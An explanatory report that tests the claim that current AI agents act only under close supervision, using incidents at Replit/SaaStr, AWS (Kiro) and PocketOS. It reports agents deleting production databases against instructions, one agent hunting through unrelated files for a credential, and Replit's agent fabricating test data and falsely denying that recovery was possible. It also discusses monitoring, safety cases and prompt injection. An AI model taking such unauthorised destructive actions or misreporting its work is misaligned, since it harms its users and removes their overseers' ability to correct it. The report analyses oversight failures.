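# Do current AI models act only under close human supervision? Coding agents, computer-use agents and the limited-autonomy argument

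## The claim that current models act only under close human supervision

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Agents now write and run software, fill in web forms and change records in systems that businesses depend on. Some people who worry about where this technology is heading are calm about current models. One reason they give is the limited-autonomy argument, which holds that even if a current model has something badly wrong with it, it cannot cause a catastrophe because people closely supervise what it does.

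The claim that current models act only under close human supervision is about how people deploy models, so it is easier to check than most claims about AI risk. Checking it requires some knowledge of what happens between a model's output and a change in the world.

### From a request to a deleted folder

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers in *How tool use works* that "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer first gives the model a list of tools and the form that each tool's inputs must take. When a tool is needed, the model outputs a tool call, a structured block that requests one action by giving the tool's name and inputs. An ordinary program around the model reads the block, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces another call or a final answer. One user message can set off any number of calls.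 For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, and the action is usually over before the developer's program receives any notice of it.

So the surrounding program is where somebody could refuse. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a project, and the model requests a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that deletes a folder of old logs. Anthropic documents the checks that follow, in this order:

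1. Hooks, which are small programs the developer has set up beforehand, run first and can block the call.
2. A deny rule that matches the call blocks it, even in the most permissive mode.
3. An ask rule that matches sends the call out for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, may approve the call.
5. An allow rule may approve it.
6. Whatever remains undecided goes to the approval callback, a piece of the developer's own code that can put the question to a person.

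The question at the end is a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve or refuse one tool call before it runs. In the default mode, with no rules about deletion, the request to delete the log folder reaches this prompt. In "acceptEdits" mode, Claude Code approves deletions inside the project folder at the fourth step, so the logs are deleted without anyone being asked. Any setting that lets tool calls run without a person approving each one is a form of auto-approve. Anthropic warns developers that auto-approved calls never reach the callback, so a safety check placed there won't run for those calls.

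A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. It limits what a command can touch once it runs, regardless of who approved it. OpenAI separates sandboxing from approval in Codex, its coding agent. The "sandbox mode" sets what Codex can technically do, and the "approval policy" sets when it must request approval.

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on credentials and production systems. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, and the system generally cannot distinguish an employee from an agent running on the employee's laptop. A production system is the live system that customers use, rather than a copy for development or testing. A wrong command that would waste an afternoon of someone's work in a test copy can affect customers' data when run with a production credential.

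### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the limited-autonomy argument goes like this:

1. **Supervision premise.** A person reviews an agent's consequential actions before or while they happen.
2. **Access premise.** An agent can reach only the systems its task needs.
3. **Recovery premise.** People notice an agent's errors in time and can undo them.
4. **Conclusion.** Even a misaligned model could not now cause a catastrophe.

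A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not want. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

This layout of the argument is a reconstruction. People who make the claim usually do so in a single sentence, nearly always about supervision. The claim needs the other two premises to cover times when the supervisor is inattentive or absent.

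Each premise describes a successive barrier to lasting damage. An action has to get past review, reach something important, and then either go unnoticed or be hard to undo. The conclusion can therefore hold even if one premise is false. A deleted customer database may be evidence that nobody was watching the agent, but it is far from a catastrophe. It would be more worrying if the barriers failed together for the same reason, as when an agent runs unattended with a single credential that gives access to both the live data and the backups.

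The barriers also have to hold when the model is not deeply misaligned. An agent can take an overeager action, going beyond what the user authorised in order to complete the user's task. An attacker can also divert the agent from that task through prompt injection, by planting instructions in content the agent reads. Both kinds of failure test the same premises that a malign model would test, so they also count as evidence about the argument.

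Each premise has a soft spot that the vendors and their critics have already described. For supervision it is the bypassed callback. For access, Anthropic gives the case of a rule that bars writing to a folder of secrets: the rule stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still write there, and only enforcement by the operating system closes the gap. Agents that work through a screen raise a broader version of the problem. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025)

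 lists what such an agent can do with its user's own level of control: delete files, impersonate the user on social media, or buy things with a stored credit card, all without tripping an alarm. For recovery, Claude Code saves a restore point at each message from the user, but Anthropic cautions that rewinding does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already worked on that file with its editing tools. The logs in the example above would probably stay deleted.

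The argument's conclusion would also be limited even if all three premises were true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a malicious user can exploit a system with very little autonomy, and a well-meaning user can act on its bad advice. According to the same paper, the value of review depends on whether reviewers can assess the actions put before them. A person who clicks "yes" on a command they cannot read provides little supervision.

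### Who has made the claim

The phrase "limited autonomy" comes from a warning by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*: "While current AI systems have limited autonomy, work is underway to change this." The paper first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science*, the version quoted here, the following May. Their evidence that this work was underway was GPT-4, a "non-autonomous" model that people had quickly adapted to browse the web, use other software, and design and carry out chemistry experiments. They saw limited autonomy as a temporary feature of AI systems in 2023. They also expected competition to reduce human oversight, because companies that kept paying people to verify AI decisions might lose out to companies that did not.

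Later reassurances rely on supervision to different degrees. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's Claude Opus 4 model at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, discussed the attempt to show that the model was safe to deploy in a November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. He explained that his team had hoped to make three independent arguments: the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, it is not inclined to, and people would catch it if it tried. The first argument was already difficult to make because, with no monitoring and nobody trying to stop them, he said, "models can just do a lot of quite scary things." On the third, he conceded that no leading laboratory had all the infrastructure needed to make the case compelling.

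Both admissions are a problem for the limited-autonomy argument. Bowman did judge the overall risk very low and was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But as models become able to do more damage, reassurance has to depend more on people noticing problems and intervening, and he thought that part was unfinished.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, similarly concluded that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Its reasons are mostly about what the models cannot yet do, which is a different argument from saying that humans supervise them closely. The report also recorded the view of some experts that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour, which is close to the supervision premise.

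### Permission and capability

The other argument is that models are too unreliable to carry out a long harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 report that agents fail at longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often cannot adapt to obstacles, so they cannot sustain the independent operation that a loss of control would require. They wrote this in February 2026 and added that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the argument has to be rechecked often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", but it cites the international report for this point, so it adds little independent support.

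Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a similar reassurance in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He said researchers are still working "on easy mode" because "our models aren't really superhuman yet". That reason is about the models' capabilities and doesn't depend on who approves their shell commands.

A model's capability is separate from the permission people give it to act. Suppose a small firm's agent reads invoices and drafts payments, which the owner then sends. If the owner lets the agent send payments itself, it can empty the account, even though the model is no more capable than before. If the vendor instead swaps in a much better model and the owner changes nothing, the agent still cannot send payments. In OpenAI's Codex, users can make the first kind of change with one word in a settings file. When they set the approval policy to "never", the agent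 does not stop to ask for approval.

The claim that models are closely supervised is separate from the claim that they are too incapable to cause a catastrophe. People confuse the two because both make models look safe, but refuting one does not refute the other. Agents that act without review may still be too clumsy to do anything catastrophic, and strict permissions might still contain highly competent agents. The danger comes if agents are both highly competent and free of such limits.

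*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's approved scope. This figure cannot show how often boundaries hold, because incidents usually get reported when a boundary has failed. It does suggest that many of these agents exceeded their scope because no technical control stopped them.

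### How permissions widened, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 most people used language models in a chat window. The model produced text, and if the text was code or an email, a person copied it out and used it.

Anthropic opened tool use to developers as a public beta in April 2024, and Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* gives a tool that looks up the weather as its example. More consequential tools followed within a year. In October 2024, Anthropic released a beta that let a model operate a computer's cursor and keyboard. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs shell commands, that February. Agents could access cloud accounts, the rented computers and storage on which many companies run their products, without a separate product release, because an agent with a shell on a developer's machine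 can use the credentials stored there unless a sandbox hides them.

Supervision of coding agents has loosened as their access has grown. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Code* product page that the agent "requires explicit permission before modifying files or running commands". That roughly describes Manual mode, in which Claude Code stops before most such actions. But Anthropic also says that new terminal sessions in current versions start by default in auto mode, where an automated classifier, not the user, decides whether a risky tool call may run. Users can also start sessions on remote machines and close their laptops while the work continues.

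OpenAI built a second agent to review Codex's requests to leave its sandbox because, it argued, a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation. Bengio and colleagues had predicted roughly this pressure in the *Science* paper, because checking by people is expensive and organisations that have to compete may cut back on it.

Whether the three premises hold up under these conditions depends on what happened in particular cases. Four questions get at it:

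1. Who gave the agent its access, and did the task need that much?
2. Who reviewed its actions, if anyone did, and was it before or after they took effect?
3. Who noticed the error, and how long did that take?
4. What could people undo, and what was gone for good?

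## Replit's agent and the deleted SaaStr database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he used Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. On the ninth day he said on X that the agent had deleted the live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin posted about the project as he went, so the case is unusually easy to follow, but nearly all the evidence comes from him.

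### Nine days in July

Lemkin numbered the days of his project. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates Day 4 to 13 July and Day 8 to 17 July, so Day 1 was 10 July. In a Day 7 post on SaaStr, he explained that his goal was to build a commercial-grade app entirely inside Replit without a developer. He put his chances at 50/50. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly subscription.

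*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) goes through Lemkin's posts day by day and shows that the agent had caused problems before the deletion. By 13 July it had overwritten the database once without asking and was adding invented people to it. By 16 July it was reporting made-up test results. Lemkin complained the next day that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". In a video covered by The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he also described a 4,000-record database full of fictional people.

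Lemkin responded with firmer orders, including a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software. The project's replit.md file, which held standing instructions for the agent, included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". He later counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

Reports differ by a day or so on when the agent deleted the database. The best evidence is Lemkin's "Day 9" post, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces with the date 18 July. Lemkin writes that "yesterday" he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages by the end of the day, "And then -- it deleted our production database", which points to 17 July. According to Rebholz, Lemkin worked past midnight and found the database empty in the early hours of 18 July. Both accounts can be right if the deletion happened late on the night of 17 July. The Register dates Lemkin's post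 about the recovery to 19 July, while LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July, but this may only be a time zone difference.

The agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in, as quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. It later attributed the loss to a command it had run without permission, `npm run db:push`. Such a command typically changes a database's structure to match the definitions in the project's code, and it can remove whole tables in the process. The agent said the lost data included records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

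When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Lemkin was back at work on 19 July. On the 20th he tried another code freeze and posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. He added that the agent had broken the new freeze seconds after that post.

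### An instruction and an enforced control

Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction that the model processed along with the rest of the conversation to compute its next output. Capital letters and repetition may have made the model more likely to follow the instruction, but they couldn't block a command that violated it. When the model requested the push command, the program around it ran the command. The database accepted it because the agent's development session had direct access to live data.

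An enforced control, such as the deny rule in Claude Code's sequence of checks, acts on a request after the model has made it. For a database, the simplest enforced control is a read-only credential. The database rejects any deletion attempted with that credential, whether the model misunderstood its task, took an overeager action or followed a prompt injection.

Lemkin had no such control to switch on. Replit acknowledged in a blog post, carried by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". Professional developers usually keep the two separate. Some Replit users had set up a second database with an outside provider months earlier, but Lemkin didn't know he needed one. He later wrote on SaaStr that his team "never thought" the preview and development databases would be the same one.

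Instructions are still worth giving because they make mistakes rarer and can express wishes that are hard to turn into permissions, such as "show me the plan first". But the limited-autonomy argument is supposed to cover misaligned models too, which may not follow instructions, so it can't rely on a safeguard that works only when the model obeys. Lemkin's eleven warnings therefore add very little to the supervision premise.

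### The agent's account of itself

Press coverage emphasized the agent's apparent remorse. In messages that Lemkin posted, the agent described "a catastrophic error in judgment", and Tom's Hardware highlighted the phrase "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95.

These messages are poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. A model asked to explain itself produces a likely continuation of the conversation, just as it does when generating any other text. Here, an angry user was demanding reasons for a disaster. A person in that position might well plead panic, and the model has learned from a great deal of human writing. Torsten Volk, an analyst TechTarget interviewed about vibe coding in general, described the problem as a model that "just predicts what 'sounds right'".

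The agent's reports of what it did deserve more weight than its claim to have panicked, which has no comparable backing. The session's record could include the commands it ran, so the agent can draw on that record when it reports them, and an engineer can check what it says. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, separately confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

The messages also contained errors. According to LatestLY, the agent told Lemkin it had destroyed months of work, but he had started building the app about a week earlier. It was also wrong about the rollback. The order of events is unclear too. In SaaStr's later account, the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands. If so, the push command may not have been what emptied the database. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", in a statement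 quoted by NDTV, so Replit evidently didn't think the chat messages had settled the matter.

The word "lied" has a similar problem. In one post, quoted by 80 Level, Lemkin asked both why Replit had lied about the rollback and why it did not know how the feature worked. If it did not know, it was not lying. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would account for the false statement about rollback. This explains the invented test results less well, because the agent had produced those values itself.

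None of this rules out bad motives on the model's part. Investigators could learn more by rerunning the same situation many times with details changed, to see when the deletion recurs. But the agent's behavior undermined supervision whatever its intent. According to Rebholz, Lemkin was a self-admitted non-coder who spent about 80% of his time clicking through the app to look for faults. He relied on the agent's reports for what he couldn't see on the screen, and some of those reports were made up.

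### What Replit promised and what it shipped

Masad wrote on 20 July that data loss of this kind was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and he offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced that Replit would separate development and production databases, make the agent search Replit's documentation, and build a chat-only mode for planning without changing code.

The database separation came first, and HackerNoon reported its release on the following Monday, 21 July. It initially covered new apps, and developers had to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, lists the documentation search as already added and the chat-only mode as still to come. Replit later released that mode as Plan Mode. An article on it by Sawers (2026)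 is dated 1 October 2025, so users waited roughly ten weeks.

Replit now states in its documentation that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". The agent reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. If this restriction works as described, it is an enforced control and would have blocked the command the agent reported running in July 2025.

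Separating the development and live databases still leaves gaps. The agent can delete a table from the development database, and that change reaches the live database when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. That is a real improvement, but the user may be someone like Lemkin, who cannot judge the change from the code. The separation also doesn't protect an outside database that the app uses through a credential stored in the project. Under Replit's older system, a person who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until June 2026.

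Tom's Hardware expected that the freeze command would now "actually stick", but Lemkin was doubtful. Plan Mode lets a user discuss the project without the agent changing code, and he doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

### A careless user or a careless product

Some observers mostly blamed Lemkin. The Stack doubted his story and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide clearly described a rollback that included database changes. Rebholz thought the most basic development practices would have prevented the loss. Lemkin had also seen the agent overwrite the database on 13 July but kept the same setup. He admitted on Day 7 that he was pushing the limits of vibe coding.

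But Replit was selling to people like him. The Register reported that the company called itself "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" who had built software that saved $145,000. Such a customer has no reason to know that development and production should be separate, and cannot review a database command even if a permission prompt displays it. Replit chose to use a single database for both, and it let the agent change live data without an enforced approval step. Masad's response did not blame the customer.

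The second reading is more convincing. Lemkin was reckless to continue after the first overwrite, but his mistake was trusting a default that the vendor could have made safe, and did make safer within days of his complaint. Who was to blame hardly matters for the supervision premise, because users now include people who cannot read code.

The case can't show how agents perform when competent engineers are in charge. Later deletions at Amazon Web Services and PocketOS bear more directly on that question.

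### Access, review, discovery and recovery

Lemkin didn't know that Replit gave the agent access to the live database by default. The task required only a development database, so the premise that an agent has only the access it needs was false before the agent did anything wrong.

Nobody reviewed the push command before it ran. Lemkin had given a general order beforehand and looked at the results afterwards.

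He discovered the loss himself, apparently within hours, when he returned to the project. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that gives the same sequence, in which he told the agent to freeze the code, came back, and found the records gone. An empty database is very easy to notice, though, and a few hundred altered phone numbers could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

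Accounts differ on who restored the deleted records. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, Fast Company credits Replit, and Lemkin's post says only that the rollback worked. Hackaday wrongly claims that Replit had no rollback feature. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, describes one that saves code and data at each checkpoint and can restore both with one click.

The recovery premise therefore held, with some luck. A usable earlier version of the database survived the deletion, and the rollback went ahead even though the agent had said it was impossible. According to SaaStr's account, this false statement "nearly prevented data recovery". A more trusting user might have started again from an empty database while a good copy was still available.

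Lemkin kept using Replit and went on to build more than a dozen apps with it, but he limited what the agent could reach. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, he explains that the company now keeps its ten years of articles outside the systems the agent works on, so that the agent cannot destroy them if it "goes a bit crazy".

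## Deletions at Amazon Web Services and PocketOS: agents with more access than intended

Agents deleted parts of live systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, in April 2026. Unlike Jason Lemkin, the non-programmer who lost a database to Replit's agent, AWS's engineers and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, build and run software for a living. In both cases the agent had more access than anyone had intended, and Amazon argues that this makes its outage a human mistake and not an AI one.

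### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon sells Kiro to customers and also uses it internally, where managers closely track progress toward a target of 80% weekly use.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a system that customers use in mid-December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report in detail.

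An environment here means the servers, settings and other resources that a service needs to run. Engineers often describe an environment in a template, so that they can delete it and build a fresh copy. This is a quick way to clear a stubborn fault on a test system, but on a production system customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS bills and a regular critic of the company, says in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the environment was deleted and replaced through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building from templates, but he gives no source for that detail. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

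The outage was small. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Amazon said that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It said the fault was in one of its two regions in mainland China, while Quinn writes that Cost Explorer went down throughout AWS in mainland China. Amazon's statements leave out who noticed the fault and why the repair took so long. None of the accounts mentions lost data.

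Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage. According to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, three of them linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding assistants. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. These statements could all be true even if an AI tool contributed to a second outage somewhere in the company.

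### How an agent can skip a second person's approval

Many companies want two people involved in any change to a production system. An engineer submits the change, and a colleague must read and approve it before a deployment program applies it. But engineers may also have direct access to the live system, which they need when something breaks at night. They take on a role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions, and send commands without going through the deployment program. If the role allows deletion and nobody has attached an approval requirement to it, AWS carries out the deletion.

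An agent that an engineer starts from such a session can use the same role. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers could make changes without the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. The access Kiro inherited therefore had no two-person rule to bypass.

Amazon says that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action and that users configure which actions it may take. But that request goes to the engineer who set the task, so the same person assigns the work and approves it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed its actions.

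Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not". Developers outside Amazon evidently skip review too. The same article cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it to their project.

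### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon publicly rebutted the Financial Times report. It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. The senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

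Amazon and its employees largely agree on what happened. The Cost Explorer outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and an agent that requested it. Amazon attributes the outage to the role's permissions, while its employees emphasize the agent's request. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is the weakest part of its case because, according to the only detailed account, Kiro chose deletion as the way to do the job.

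It also isn't clear which "user" made the error. Somebody configured a role with too much access, and the engineer who later used that role may have had no part in configuring it. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect the reputation of a product.

Amazon's version is no more reassuring about the limited-autonomy argument than its employees' version. The argument assumes that agents have only the access they are meant to have. By Amazon's account, misconfigured access controls made that assumption false at one of the companies best equipped to configure them correctly.

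### Amazon's review rules in 2026

Amazon says the safeguards AWS added after the December outage include mandatory peer review for production access, and the Financial Times also mentioned staff training. Amazon describes the review in half a sentence, so it's hard to judge how strict it is or whether engineers can waive it in an emergency.

It is disputed whether Amazon's retail business followed. In early March 2026 its shopping site failed several times, and one failure stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the failures. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer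 to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon said reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and that the later one no longer mentioned generative AI. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Treadwell may have been repeating an existing sign-off rule, which would make both the note and the denial accurate, but Amazon hasn't offered that explanation.

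A rule like this also needs people with time to review. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and Quinn says that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

Kiro's own developers have described a more careful arrangement, in which an agent investigates alarms from the live service (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put a check on the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent delivered a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. The agent still does a lot of unattended work on a production system, but it leaves changes to a person.

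### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane was working with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can run on models from several companies. He had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The next day Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X, gave this sequence:

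1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the block of storage on which Railway keeps a customer's data.
4. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
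5. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and the production database disappeared along with the volume's backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

This is a nearly pure example of an overeager action. Crane mentions no planted instructions and no sign that the model had a goal other than finishing its task. A person who encountered the same mismatch could have stopped and asked which credential to use.

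### The token, the missing confirmation and the backups

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway did not warn him that it could also delete storage, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens did exist. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and outside apps can get their own permissions. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access.

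Each of them has a point. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion of live data. But the account, workspace and project tokens all allow the same operations and differ in where they work. Crane believed he had a token that could only change domains, and nothing in Abdelwahab's list quite matches that.

The next safeguard should have been a confirmation step. On Railway's website, a person who deleted a volume had 48 hours to change their mind. When the same deletion came through the API, which other programs use to send Railway instructions, it took effect immediately and the customer could not reverse it. That made some sense for deployment scripts, because a script's author has already decided what it should do and a request for confirmation would break it. Crane's agent used the same API, but no person had decided to delete the volume.

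Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those made through the API. A delay works even if the person approving the deletion isn't paying attention, as long as somebody notices the loss within two days.

The backups were deleted along with the database because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Such backups can restore last week's version of a corrupted table, but they don't help if the whole volume is deleted. One request with one token therefore bypassed the limits on access and removed the customer's means of recovery.

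Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor supplied its own. The agent later quoted one that banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, although its intent did. Lemkin had relied on the same kind of instruction, and it failed. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

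He cites Cursor's promises that its guardrails can stop calls that would destroy a production environment. Nobody stopped the deletion, but he doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to auto-approve, so the agent may have run the command without a prompt, or someone may have clicked past one.

### A weekend on old data

Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X, and Cooper answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms piece the bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails.

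Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for an answer from Railway. His customers were already operating again by then, with large gaps in their data. He does not say how long the software was completely down.

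Railway recovered the data after about two days. Crane confirmed this in a post dated 27 April, which is reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used.

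So the recovery premise held for the data, although Crane could not have known that it would, and neither could Railway for a day or more. Recovering the data did not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

Railway's post independently supports the main technical claims: an agent found a token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, the deletion was immediate, and Railway later restored everything. The rest comes from Crane alone, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the purpose of the token, the choice of model, the written rules and the harm to customers. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he presumably relied on Crane for this, since Railway's records would show the request it received and not the conversation in Cursor. Early press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered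 AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, largely retells Crane's account. By the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and he had an interest in stressing the vendors' failures over his own decision to keep a token where an agent could read it.

Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the facts, but it is no better evidence of motive than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

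### Any tool, any employee

Amazon's broadest defence is that the Cost Explorer outage could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This argument has considerable merit, because ordinary automation has done AWS far more damage than Kiro did. In December 2021, a program meant to make AWS's network more reliable set off outages across the internet (Fortune, 2021). In October 2025, a bug in automation software caused a 15-hour failure that disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Even Quinn, who mocks Amazon's statements at length, doesn't think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous.

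The defence also suggests the right fixes. Access tokens with narrow permissions, a second reviewer and delayed deletion protect a company from a tired employee's mistakes as well as from an agent's destructive actions, whatever led the agent to take them.

But a conventional tool follows steps that a programmer chose. If a deployment script deletes a volume, a programmer wrote that deletion into it, and a colleague could have read the line beforehand. The engineers using Kiro asked for certain changes, and according to the Financial Times, the agent came up with the deletion. PocketOS is a clearer case. According to Crane, the agent lacked what it needed for its plan, searched files unrelated to its task, and used a credential meant for something else. An ordinary developer tool does that only if somebody has programmed it to.

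This changes how much access is too much. The risk from an agent depends on everything it can reach, including a token that somebody left in a file last year and forgot, whereas the risk from a script depends on what is written in it. Companies have long let engineers hold more permissions than they use, mostly without harm, because few engineers go looking for keys to try, but an agent that treats an obstacle as a problem to solve may well do so.

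The comparison with an employee is harder to dismiss, since employees also decide how to do a task, and some have deleted production databases. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows why they are running a command, understands what "production" means, and stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. He offers no figures for this, and many people have made a mistake worse by trying to fix it without telling anyone.

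Error rates would be better evidence here than anecdotes. The statement that "the same issue could occur" would be true even if agents caused ten times as many deletions as people. Amazon says it has seen no sign of a difference between the two, but it hasn't published any counts. Agents also work faster, so if an agent made destructive errors as often per command as an engineer but ran twenty times as many commands, the company would have twenty times as many errors to catch.

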